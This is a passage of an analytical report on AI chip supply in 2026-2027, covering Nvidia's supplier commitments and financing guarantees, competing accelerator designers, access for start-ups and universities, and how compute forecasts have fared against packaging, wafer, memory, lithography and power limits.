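The April and July totals appear in Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. The October 2026 total comes from two press accounts of the November results, 刘蕊's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026) and Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* exaggerated the increase, putting it at almost $250 billion in one quarter, when Nvidia's totals for April and July are $160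 billion apart.

Nvidia attributed the July increase in commitments mainly to memory, which had become much more expensive, so the commitments grew faster in dollars than in chips.

Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* breaks the $279 billion down by fiscal year. As of July, Nvidia expected to pay $92 billion by January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and $12 billion after that. Although its supply agreements run to the end of the decade, it expected to pay nearly all the money in the first two and a half years.

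These sums are not excessive if sales grow as Nvidia expects. At the revenue and margins it has forecast, its costs from August 2026 to January 2028 would be about $270 billion. The July commitments for the same period were $179 billion, about two thirds of that. But $92 billion of the commitments was due by January 2027, well above the roughly $66 billion of costs for those first six months. Nvidia was probably buying parts early for products it would sell later in 2027.

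Nvidia had paid far less than this in advance. Its July balance sheet showed $3.4 billion of prepaid expenses and other current assets, little more than in January, and not all of that was for suppliers. Prepayments for supply more than a year away would come under long-term assets, so total prepayments may be higher. They can't be close to $279 billion, because Nvidia's total assets were $320 billion and most of those were cash, securities, inventory and money owed by customers.

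Some of Nvidia's commitments are also less firm than a purchase. Suppliers buy materials according to criteria that Nvidia sets, and in certain cases Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust an agreement before it places firm orders, sometimes at extra cost. Nvidia does not report these cases separately from its other commitments.

### What the promises buy

A supplier that fears a glut may not add capacity, even when customers want more parts than it can make. Suppose a new production line costs $1 billion and will bring in $1.5 billion if demand holds up or $0.5 billion if it doesn't, with equal chances. On average, the supplier only breaks even. If a customer guarantees it at least $0.9 billion in revenue, the average rises to $1.2 billion and the line is worth building.

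Nvidia announced an agreement in November 2026 under which Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the substrates that sit under each package, would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the extra capacity is due in the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia made a similar agreement with Samsung Electro-Mechanics and is working with Amkor and SPIL to add packaging capacity.

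If demand falls, Nvidia has to pay for parts it cannot use. It recorded charges of $501 million for excess purchase obligations in the first half of fiscal 2027, compared with $3.1 billion a year earlier. American export rules had left it with parts for accelerators designed for China, which probably explains most of the earlier charge.

A slump in AI spending could cost much more. If Nvidia needed only half of the supply it had committed to for fiscal 2029, the surplus would be worth $44 billion. That is less than two months of operating profit at the rate Nvidia reported for the October 2026 quarter, although profits would also be lower in a slump. Few of Nvidia's competitors can match its terms because a smaller chip designer could go bankrupt if it made the same commitment and misjudged demand.

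Tom's Hardware argues that Nvidia's buying effectively denies rivals enough production capacity. This is more convincing for HBM than for the Kinsus production lines. Memory makers can add little HBM in 2027, so much of what Nvidia reserves for that year is memory someone else would have bought. The Kinsus lines might not exist without Nvidia's order, so a rival loses little if Kinsus builds them. Over several years, Nvidia's commitments probably increase both total supply and Nvidia's share of it.

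### Chips from other designers

Google avoids Nvidia's margin by designing its own TPUs. Broadcom and MediaTek prepare its designs for TSMC to manufacture and arrange much of the production. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, does the same work for Trainium, partly through Alchip. AMD sells GPUs to anyone, as Nvidia does. All of them depend on TSMC and the same three memory makers.

| Accelerators | Logic process | Memory | CoWoS demand in 2026 (Morgan Stanley) |
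|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | 5-nanometre family for Blackwell, N3 for Rubin | 192–288 GB of HBM per GPU | 875,000 wafers |
| Google TPUs | N3 for TPU v7 | twelve-layer HBM stacks in TPU v8AX | part of Broadcom's 290,000 |
| Amazon Trainium | N3 for Trainium3 | twelve-layer HBM stacks in Trainium3 | 88,000, including Alchip's share |
| AMD GPUs | N2 for the main MI400 dies | 50% more HBM in the MI400 than in the MI350 | 130,000 |

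Of these, AMD has the best chance of avoiding the N3 shortage, but it still needs HBM and packaging. Google and Amazon compete with Nvidia for all three inputs. A custom chip therefore gives its owner more control over price and design but does not increase the supply of wafers or memory.

Developers have started to design chips too. On Nvidia's August call, the Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya said that both OpenAI and Anthropic were designing them, and that OpenAI had just compared its chip, Jalapeño, favourably with Blackwell. Jensen Huang replied that many such chips handle only inference for a single cloud or service, while Nvidia's GPUs also handle training and run in every cloud. He had an obvious interest in that answer. If Jalapeño does only inference, OpenAI couldn't train models on it, but it could still free the company's GPUs for training.

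Designing its own chip is a slow way for a developer to get out of a shortage, because the work starts years before production and a new customer has no record of accurate forecasts to show TSMC. Working with Broadcom helps, because Broadcom already buys a lot of capacity. But the developer's chip then competes for that capacity with Broadcom's other projects, including Google's.

A developer can also get accelerators from several designers at once. Anthropic and Google announced in October 2025 that Anthropic would get access to up to a million TPUs, and Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. That same month, OpenAI and AMD announced a deal for six gigawatts of AMD GPUs. AMD had fewer chips to offer and less certain demand, and it in effect paid OpenAI to commit by giving it warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares. OpenAI earns the warrants as it deploys the GPUs and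 AMD meets share-price targets.

### From the chip designer to the developer

Nvidia's sales figures show who buys its GPUs, which is often different from who uses them. In the October 2026 quarter, according to 刘蕊, hyperscalers accounted for $60 billion of its data-centre revenue. The other $47 billion came from customers including neoclouds, governments, ordinary companies and AI developers with their own data centres. Estrada (2026) took this near-even split as an answer to fears of an AI bubble. However, some neoclouds rent their GPUs to hyperscalers, so hyperscalers control more of Nvidia's output than they buy.

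These sales, combined with Morgan Stanley's packaging estimates, suggest who owns new accelerators. Nvidia accounts for 59% of CoWoS demand, and hyperscalers buy about 56% of its data-centre products, which gives them 33% of the total. Broadcom's chips, mostly for Google and Meta, add 20%, and Amazon's add 6%. On these figures, hyperscalers would own nearly 60% of new accelerators, plus whatever they buy from AMD. This estimate is rough because packaging area does not measure computing power and Broadcom has other customers.

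Owning the chips also matters less to a frontier developer than having the right to use them. OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their computing power from cloud companies under long contracts. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Customers' outstanding contracts with the cloud industry grew from $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion between August and November 2026, according to Nvidia. A cloud company with a long contract can order GPUs and borrow to build a data center for them, and a start-up that arrives later has to wait for the next data center.

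Google DeepMind gets TPUs from its parent company but competes for them with Google's products and cloud customers, including Anthropic. Meta builds its own data centres and plans to deploy more of Nvidia's Rubin systems for its AI agents. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, was among the first customers for Nvidia's Vera CPU. These three developers have parent companies that can pay for chips with other income or use that income to raise money. OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade investors, lenders and suppliers to finance their chips.

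On its August call, Nvidia stated several large commitments, some in gigawatts of electrical power and others in GPUs. It expects a 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio to hold about 1.5 million GPUs, or roughly 350,000 per gigawatt, and this ratio can be used to compare the commitments.

| Buyer or user | Nvidia systems | Approximate GPUs | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 gigawatts | 4.2 million | existing and planned, through 2030 |
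| Amazon's cloud | 5.7 gigawatts | 2 million | August 2026 to July 2028 |
| All neoclouds together | 8 gigawatts | 2.8 million | installed by the end of 2026 |
| A second frontier developer, which Nvidia did not name | nearly 2 gigawatts | 0.7 million | not stated; only the part with Nvidia's credit support |

The GPU numbers are rough, especially for neoclouds, which have many older systems that use less power per GPU. The rows also overlap because OpenAI rents from clouds. Still, OpenAI's plans would give it more Nvidia capacity by 2030 than all the neoclouds together expect to have at the end of 2026. By Nvidia's figures for Blackwell and Rubin, each gigawatt requires $25 billion to $40 billion of its products, so 12 gigawatts would cost $300 billion to $480 billion.

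The same plans contain much less information about OpenAI's next training run. The Ohio site, which probably accounts for more than a third of the 12 gigawatts, will open in nine phases. Nvidia expects the first phase to open in fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028.

### How much of it goes to training

Epoch AI's spending estimates are the best public evidence on how AI companies divide their compute. They imply that Anthropic spent about 60% of its 2025 compute budget on training and other R&D and 40% on inference. For OpenAI in 2024, the R&D share was nearly three quarters. Epoch AI also estimated that final training runs took 12% of MiniMax's R&D compute spending. If the share was the same at Anthropic, final training runs took about 7% of its total compute spending, or between 4% and 14% using Epoch AI's full range for MiniMax.

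The training share may have fallen since. 刘蕊 reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026. If even a quarter of that went to inference, Anthropic would be spending about $20 billion a year on it, compared with $2.7 billion in 2025. R&D spending would have to reach $30 billion a year to keep its 60% share.

Nvidia expects the main frontier developers to account for about 15% of its data-centre revenue this year. At the 2025 proportions, their final training runs would use only about 1% of what Nvidia sells. This probably understates frontier training, because it leaves out Google's TPUs and possibly GPUs that developers rent through clouds. Even so, a shortage seems more likely to reduce a large developer's experiments, or the service it offers customers, than its final training run.

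### Nvidia as investor and guarantor

Colette Kress said in August that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier developers. It had committed another $25 billion, subject to conditions, to developers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, counts $101 billion of Nvidia equity in start-ups and neoclouds that buy its chips.

Nvidia's credit may matter more than its cash. A landlord who builds a data centre for one tenant needs to know that the tenant can pay for 20 years, and OpenAI lacks the credit rating to show that it can. So in August Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's rent and power payments at the Ohio site, which belongs to SoftBank's energy business. The guarantees are capped at $105 billion and take effect as each phase opens. They shrink as OpenAI pays its rent, and they end early if it earns a satisfactory credit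 rating.

In return, the site will host only Nvidia systems for the length of the leases, with limited exceptions. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue from each generation of equipment there. At its forecast margins, a single generation would bring in $110 billion to $145 billion of gross profit, which is more than it could lose on the guarantees. To get the credit, OpenAI gave up the option of filling most of the site with AMD's GPUs or its own Jalapeño chips.

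Nvidia uses a different arrangement for neoclouds. Lenders usually want a neocloud to rent all its capacity to one reliable customer on a long contract, which leaves nothing for start-ups. Nvidia promises to pay for part of the capacity even if it doesn't use it, so the lender can accept less certain customers for the rest. If another customer will pay more, the neocloud can take the capacity back from Nvidia and rent it to them. In some cases Nvidia also gets a share of the revenue. Nvidia had $36 billion of these commitments in July.

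Nvidia also plans to raise over $500 billion in outside capital for AI infrastructure through six large financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs. Its own guarantees had reached $118 billion by November.

### Is this circular financing?

Critics of these deals worry that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on GPUs, Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue that its own shareholders funded. Demand then looks stronger than it is, and suppliers build factories to meet it. Tunguz notes that sales to hyperscalers grew by 13% in the July quarter, while sales to other data-centre customers grew by 25%, and argues that Nvidia used its own finances to help those other customers buy.

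As payment terms lengthened, the average time customers took to pay Nvidia rose from 45 to 60 days in one quarter. Nvidia attributed the increase to large orders from customers with investment-grade credit ratings, so it is poor evidence that financially weak customers were struggling to pay.

On the August call, Kress anticipated the charge of circular financing. She said the developers' demand was real and growing faster than their credit, and that Nvidia's risk was limited because other customers could use the same GPUs. Fortune (2026) quotes her calling the platform "fungible and durable". She expected the developers that Nvidia supports to make up about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028, and customers with investment-grade credit, or a backer who has it, to make up the rest. She added that independent lenders judge every project in the neocloud deals on its merits.

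Her reply works well if one developer fails while demand for AI stays strong. Every cloud was using its Nvidia GPUs fully in 2026, so another customer would have taken OpenAI's place within weeks. But the reply is weak if demand falls everywhere, because OpenAI would be most likely to default when nobody else wanted the site. Nvidia would then owe rent on empty buildings and still have to pay for memory it had ordered in 2026.

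Kress also called the investment of nearly $50 billion a small fraction of Nvidia's expected free cash flow over the same period. In the first half of fiscal 2027 alone, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies, or 61% of its $69.9 billion in free cash flow. Her description does not fit those six months well, though she may have had a longer period in mind, and not all of those shares were in frontier developers.

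Critics overstate their case too. The $530 billion of "financial guarantees" in the Tom's Hardware headline matches the total of all Nvidia's commitments and guarantees in August. Only $108.5 billion of that total was guarantees, and more than half of the total was for supplies Nvidia needs to make its products.

The strongest evidence that demand is real comes from rental prices for GPUs already in use. According to Nvidia, rents for every generation of its GPUs were rising in November. Financing new sales would probably not have raised rents if the GPUs then sat idle. There could still be a bubble, because some renters are paying with investors' money.

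### Whether scarcity favours incumbents

刘蕊 reports that Nvidia said it charges all customers the same prices. When allocating its output, Nvidia first considers whether a customer has a site ready and funding in place. Like TSMC's data-centre inspections, these tests favour companies that already have land, power and money. Huang said in August that customers often have to secure sites two or three years ahead.

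Large companies also get easier payment terms. NVIDIA normally expects payment shortly after delivery, but gives some investment-grade customers between 90 days and a year for large data centres. Some others pay before delivery, and these advances came to $15.6 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, about twice as much as a year before. A hyperscaler can therefore start earning money from its GPUs before it pays for them, while a young company may have to raise the money first.

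Five direct customers accounted for 70% of the money owed to Nvidia in July. Some direct customers are manufacturers that build servers for many buyers, so this figure is weaker evidence of concentration among final buyers than it looks.

The growth of neoclouds is the best evidence against the view that scarcity only protects the largest buyers. Nvidia expected neoclouds' installed capacity to grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts a year later. In the July quarter, its data-centre sales to hyperscalers were 102% higher than a year earlier, but its other data-centre sales were 138% higher, so the hyperscalers' share fell.

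Hyperscalers' share of sales did rise in the next quarter, from August to October. Sales to them grew by 23% and sales to other customers by 18%, although Nvidia had forecast that the other customers would drive most of the growth. Rubin began shipping in volume that quarter. Kerravala notes that hyperscalers put it into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for the previous generation. This is what one would expect if Nvidia gives a scarce new product first to customers whose sites are ready, though one quarter is too little to establish a trend.

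New chip designers challenge incumbents less than the number of projects suggests. Jalapeño belongs to OpenAI, already one of the largest users of AI chips, and the TPU and Trainium belong to hyperscalers. These chips weaken Nvidia's position among designers but do little for small developers.

A company's age doesn't seem to matter much in itself. CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic are all far younger than Microsoft, yet they have obtained enormous numbers of accelerators. Each has a sponsor, or enough revenue and investment to sign contracts years ahead. Scarcity therefore favours companies with capital and gives Nvidia, Google and Amazon unusual power to decide which young companies get accelerators.

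### What is left for start-ups and universities

Customers who renewed multi-year contracts for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs in 2026 paid up to twice the original price, and the rent for the newer B300 rose by more than 60% after its launch. Hopper dates from 2022, and computing equipment that old normally gets cheaper. Nvidia benefits from high rents and may have chosen the most striking examples, but rents were unlikely to stay low while every cloud provider was at full capacity.

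These increases hurt most when a developer has a fixed budget. If a GPU costs $4 an hour, a university with a $1 million grant can buy 250,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 170 GPUs for about two months. After a 60% increase, it can buy 156,000, enough for 107 GPUs over the same period. A start-up that signed a three-year contract before the increase keeps its old price until the contract ends, so some of the advantage comes from renting early.

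Start-ups that use other companies' models, by contrast, saw the price of tokens, the units of text by which developers charge, fall by nearly 60% between May and November 2026. Building a product on someone else's model became cheaper, while training a model became more expensive. A shortage of accelerators can thus concentrate frontier training in a few companies while the number of companies that use AI keeps growing.

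Investors have given start-ups a lot of money to cope with this. Nvidia says global venture funding for AI exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026, and that about 70% of such funding is spent on computing. That would be about $280 billion, more than Nvidia's revenue in the two quarters to July, so the start-ups must be planning to spend much of it later. The total doesn't show how the money is divided. A few very large investments in frontier developers could account for most of it, leaving ordinary start-ups with far less.

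Nvidia publishes no waiting times, and when a cloud is full, waits can vary widely between customers. A researcher who needs eight GPUs for a week can use ones that another customer leaves idle. A researcher who needs a thousand connected GPUs for three months may have to wait until a large contract ends or a new data center opens.

Nvidia lists start-ups and research organisations among the intended users of the capacity it supports at neoclouds. But it reserves no fixed amount for them, and the neoclouds may sell to anyone who pays more. Universities have a better chance with public supercomputers, because a government can buy the machine and allocate time on scientific grounds. Nvidia counted 35 new AI supercomputers in Europe that use its chips, though companies will also use some of them.

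## How compute forecasts treat supply limits and how they have fared

In April 2025, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicted that the world would have AI chips equivalent to 18 million Nvidia H100s by the end of that year. Epoch AI now estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. Dean also thought a shortage of logic wafers was very unlikely within three years, but eleven months later SemiAnalysis was describing one. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has understood the supply chain.

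### Extending a trend

The quickest way to forecast computing power is to fit a growth rate to past sales and assume it continues, but the result depends heavily on the years chosen. Epoch AI once estimated that the total stock had grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. In October 2026 it found that the amount added each quarter had grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Over three years, the stock would grow 36-fold at 3.3 times a year and 16-fold at 2.5. The lower rate describes quarterly additions rather than the total stock, but if additions keep growing at that rate, the stock's growth will settle at about the same rate.

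New products also distort trends. Epoch AI saw signs that growth had slowed further since 2024, but the signs were not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Rubin. A jump can follow such a lull. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

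A trend already includes the effects of past shortages, so extrapolating it works well while suppliers keep finding new capacity at the same pace. But the trend doesn't show when an easy source of capacity, such as wafers taken from phone makers, is about to run out.

### Building up from packaging capacity

The alternative is to start from what factories can make:

**computing power added = wafers × packages per wafer × yield × performance per package**

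The midpoints of the CoWoS estimates given earlier are 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 70,000 at the end of 2025, 132,500 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 at the end of 2027. The first row below shows the resulting annual totals if capacity grows steadily within each year.

A wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 26 packages of 3.3 reticles, 16 of 5.5 reticles or 6 of 14 reticles, before losses at the round edge. TSMC now produces 5.5-reticle packages, according to the trade publication Capacity. The example assumes an average of 16 packages per wafer in 2025, 14 in 2026 and 12 in 2027, with a 97% yield. It also assumes performance per square millimetre of silicon improves 1.35-fold a year, the historical rate Dean used.

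| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers | 645,000 | 1,215,000 | 2,055,000 |
| Packages per wafer (assumed) | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Working packages | 10.0 million | 16.5 million | 23.9 million |
| Performance per package (2025 = 1) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Computing power added (2025 = 1) | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.8 |

In 2027 the number of packages grows by only 45%, but the computing power they add grows by a factor of 2.3. Package size affects the number of packages much more than the computing power added, because a package that takes up more of the wafer also holds more silicon. A forecaster who allows for more powerful packages but forgets that fewer fit on a wafer would predict growth by a factor of almost 2.7. The example would be too optimistic if memory took up a growing share of each package.

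For 2025, the method gives 2.8-fold growth in new computing power, close to the actual figure of 2.7 reported in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). For 2026 it gives 2.5, the same as the current trend. Epoch AI's estimates imply that chip designers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. At the growth rates in the table, they would sell about 33 million in 2026 and 76 million in 2027.

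TSMC's growth forecast also fits the capacity series. The company expects CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030*. Five years of 80% growth would multiply capacity by about 19. If TSMC reaches 210,000 wafers a month in 2027, that growth rate implies it started from about 11,000 in 2022, a little below the estimates for the end of 2023.

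But some of this packaging will go to other chips. Digital Citizen reports a forecast that AMD's Venice server CPUs will need 270,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027, up from 50,000 in 2026. If TSMC supplied them in full, accelerators would get about 1.5 times as many wafers as in 2026 instead of 1.7, and new computing power would grow by a factor of 2.1 instead of 2.3.

### If N3 or memory is the limit

SemiAnalysis estimates that AI's share of N3 output will rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. That alone would give AI 1.4 times as many N3 wafers. If TSMC also raises total N3 output by 25% (an assumption, since TSMC publishes no figure), AI would get 1.8 times as many.

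Part of that increase only replaces the 5-nanometre wafers used in Blackwell. If those wafers supplied a third of accelerators' silicon in 2026 and none in 2027, total silicon would grow by a factor of 1.2, although N3's denser circuits would make up for some of the difference.

SK Hynix expects the industry to supply about 25% more DRAM in 2027. HBM supply would grow at the same rate if its share of DRAM stayed at about 9%, or to 1.67 times its 2026 level if its share rose to 12%. Designers are also getting more computing from each gigabyte of memory. Dean projected that a Rubin would have 2.4 times the performance of a Blackwell. It has 1.5 times the memory, so its performance per gigabyte would be 1.6 times as high, or about 1.26 times as high each year over two years.

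| If this is the limit in 2027 | Growth in the input available to AI | Growth in computing power per unit | Growth in new computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | 1.7 | 1.35 | 2.3 |
| CoWoS, after AMD's server CPUs | 1.5 | 1.35 | 2.1 |
| N3 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 2.4 |
| N3, after replacing 5-nanometre wafers | 1.2 | 1.35 | 1.6 |
| HBM, same share of DRAM | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.6 |
| HBM, larger share of DRAM | 1.67 | 1.26 | 2.1 |

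The table suggests that memory and N3 are more likely than CoWoS to hold growth well below 2 times, though the slowest-growing input isn't necessarily the binding constraint, since it may have been plentiful in 2026. The HBM rows are the least certain because designers can change how much memory they use. A Rubin Ultra with four times the memory of a Rubin, as SemiAnalysis expected in March, would have cut performance per gigabyte sharply.

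Forecasts that compare only the central estimate for each supply limit will overestimate growth. Suppose CoWoS, N3 and HBM could each support growth of 1.6, 2.0 or 2.4 times, with equal chances and independently of one another. A forecaster using the central estimates would predict growth of 2.0 times. But output follows the lowest of the three limits, and there is a 70% chance that at least one is 1.6, so growth averages only about 1.7 times. The bias is smaller in practice because TSMC plans its packaging around its wafers, so those two limits are not independent.

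The N3 figure for 2027 cannot be extended to later years either, because once AI has 86% of the wafers, taking the rest would increase its supply by only 16%. After that, growth depends on new fabs and N2. TSMC plans to increase its combined capacity for N2 and A16, the process after it, by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, but phone makers will want much of that capacity.

### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

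Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, examined whether training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first limit and chip production the next.

Epoch AI treated packaging and HBM as the constraints on chip supply. TSMC planned to expand CoWoS capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and its recent expansions had ranged from 30% to 100%, so Epoch AI assumed that accelerator production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. It expected leading-edge wafer output to grow by only 5% to 20% a year, with data-centre GPUs taking about 20% of the wafers. From this it estimated that a single developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents in one training run by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

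Epoch AI's packaging forecast has held up well. Capacity grew by nearly 90% in both 2025 and 2026, near the top of Epoch AI's range and well above TSMC's announced plan. Its estimate of AI's share of wafers looks too low. AI chips' share of N3 output in 2026, close to 60%, amounts to at least 700,000 wafers, or about a fifth of all the 3- to 5-nanometre wafers made in 2025, excluding Blackwell chips. That total includes CPUs and networking chips, but accelerators' share is still rising. Epoch AI considered the possibility that Nvidia would outbid Apple, which had once taken about 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output, but left it out of its main estimate.

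The 2030 figure still looks reachable. Epoch AI assumed that one developer might own 10% to 40% of the world's GPUs and use about 80% of them for training. If the developer owned 25%, a training run on 100 million H100-equivalents would require a world stock of about 500 million. The stock was 20 million at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow by a factor of 1.9 a year to reach that level by the end of 2030, which is slower than its recent growth.

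The power estimate has been the least accurate so far. In its central calculation, Epoch AI projected that American AI data centres would have about 30 gigawatts in 2030, up from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, puts global AI capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. If 70% of that was in the United States, the country already had about 20 gigawatts. The estimates may define capacity differently, but power, which Epoch AI expected to run short first, has grown much faster than it assumed.

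### What the AI 2027 forecast got right

Dean's forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress from the AI Futures Project. Dean assumed that CoWoS and HBM production would double every year. He then divided by about 1.2 because bigger packages and taller memory stacks would be harder to make, leaving growth of 1.65 times a year. Chips would also become 1.35 times more efficient each year, so computing power would grow about 2.2 times a year.

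| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast for the world stock (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| Sold, from Epoch AI's estimates | about 20 million | about 52 million, if recent growth holds | |
| Running, if chips take a quarter to install | about 16 million | about 42 million | |
| Dean's forecast for AI data-centre power | 15 gigawatts | 29 gigawatts | 62 gigawatts |

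The 2026 estimates assume that computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 over the year, the rate Epoch AI reported for a recent twelve-month period. By those estimates, Dean's totals for both years are very accurate. But he overestimated the stock at the end of 2024, putting it at 8.5 million when Epoch AI's estimates imply about 7 million, and he underestimated growth in 2025, expecting the stock to double when it tripled.

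Dean was wrong about wafers because he pooled N3 with the 5-nanometre family. He calculated that AI chips used at most 3% of the combined capacity in 2023 and would use no more than about 40% by 2027, even if production doubled every year. That ceiling may prove correct, but accelerators moved to N3 together, and in March 2026 Chiam and colleagues expected that for two years TSMC would be unable to add enough N3 capacity to meet demand.

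Dean also underestimated how much power and money the chips would need. He assumed 750 watts of data-centre power for each H100-equivalent in 2025. At the end of that year, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1,100 watts each. Dean forecast $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026. Nvidia expects nearly $800 billion of capital spending from the five largest hyperscalers alone, although some of that is for other purposes.

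Memory forecasters made a similar error with prices. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* describes a 2024 model that forecast industry revenue of $214 billion from DRAM and flash storage in 2026. SK Hynix alone earned the equivalent of about $79 billion in the third quarter. Most of the difference came from higher prices, so a forecaster who predicted revenue correctly could still have greatly overestimated the amount of memory.

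### Lithography as a later limit

Several newer forecasts predict that compute growth will slow towards the end of the decade because of the limited supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print the finest patterns on logic and DRAM wafers, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. New buildings and packaging lines cannot replace them, so the number of machines limits total leading-edge production.

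Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in AI computing power will slow from about 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times by 2031, when AI data centres would use about 370 gigawatts. Its draft version, *Compute Forecast*, used an S-shaped curve to extend the AI Futures Project's estimate of 300 gigawatts by 2030 for another year. The AI Futures Project had lowered that estimate from 435 gigawatts.

To check its forecast, Europe 2031 builds on an estimate by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis and assumes there will be about 700 EUV machines by 2031. These could in theory produce chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onwards. The forecast growth from 30 to 370 gigawatts would use about 40% of that. The check shows that the forecast is physically possible, but not that EUV causes the slowdown, which was already in the curve. EUV would be the limit only if phones, ordinary memory and other products kept most of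 the remaining 60%.

*Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, from the newsletter Capital Regime Intelligence, reports that ASML also plans to raise production capacity for its standard EUV machines by about 30% in 2027. This would add much less than 30% to chip production. If fabs had 300 machines and ASML raised deliveries from 60 to 78 a year (invented numbers), the stock would grow by 26% instead of 20%. *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) describes a plan by the energy data company Enverus to track five signals every quarter, including EUV orders and the use of packaging lines. EUV orders are particularly useful because they come years before the chips.

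Growth in computing power could slow even without a shortage of machines. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that developers scale up in steps so that they can stop if one disappoints, and that each step takes longer than the last because it requires new data centres and fabs. If every step multiplies computing power by ten, computing power grows 3.2-fold a year when a step takes two years and 2.2-fold a year when it takes three.

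### Nvidia's guidance and unmet demand

Nvidia's August 2026 guidance for fiscal 2028 allows a rough estimate of the shortage. Nvidia expected supply to limit revenue growth to about 70%, while Colette Kress said customers' forecasts "point to our growth doubling next year". If she meant that revenue would double, customers want $200 of products for every $100 Nvidia sells in fiscal 2027 but will get $170, leaving about 15% of their demand unmet.

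The wording allows a very different answer. Jensen Huang said revenue had grown by about 100% in the current year, so "growth doubling" could mean growth of 200%. Customers would then want $300 of products, and 43% of demand would go unmet. Joe Moore, a Morgan Stanley analyst, assumed 100% growth when he asked about the gap, and Huang did not correct him. But Huang later said that growth would be "a lot higher" than 70% without the supply limit, and he gave no number.

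The 15% unmet share is also very sensitive to inflated orders. It falls to about 6% if customers' forecasts are 10% too high, and to zero if they are 18% too high.

Even a precise revenue figure would be a poor guide to computing power while Nvidia is switching products. Nvidia earns about $25 billion per gigawatt of Blackwell systems and $40 billion per gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. If it sold only Blackwells in fiscal 2027 and only Rubins in fiscal 2028, 70% more revenue would come from just 6% more gigawatts. The actual switch will be more gradual, and a gigawatt of Rubins does far more computing than a gigawatt of Blackwells. Some of the extra revenue will also come from CPUs and networking, which don't give developers more accelerators.

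In November Nvidia raised the forecast to 75%, which would reduce the unmet share from 15% to 12.5% if demand had not changed. Shilov reports that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its prices for fiscal 2028. Some of the five-point increase may therefore come from price changes, and the rest from new supply.

Nvidia also has a reason to promise less than it expects to deliver. It forecast $108 billion of revenue for the August-to-October quarter, plus or minus 2%, and reported $115.8 billion. Its guidance is therefore weak evidence of how far supply will fall short of demand, though it is good evidence that Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales through fiscal 2028. An executive who expected weak demand would be taking a large risk by claiming that supply was the limit.

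### Power, buildings and money

Some people in the industry think the scarcest input is a finished building with electricity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that he had chips in stock that he could not plug in because he lacked such buildings. But C.C. Wei said on TSMC's January 2026 earnings call that cloud companies had been planning their power supplies for years and had told him TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck.

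Both could be right about their own customers or sites. Rising GPU rental prices don't show whether chips or buildings are the limit, because a shortage of either reduces the number of running GPUs. Idle chips or empty buildings would be better evidence. If buildings are the limit, accelerators pile up in warehouses and customers ask Nvidia to deliver later, whereas if chips are the limit, finished data centers sit empty.

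Epoch AI's estimates imply that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Much of the gap between chips sold and chips running is normal, since Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers to a server maker. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The short wait is evidence against a general shortage of buildings, although a company can also keep the wait short by refusing delivery until a building is ready.

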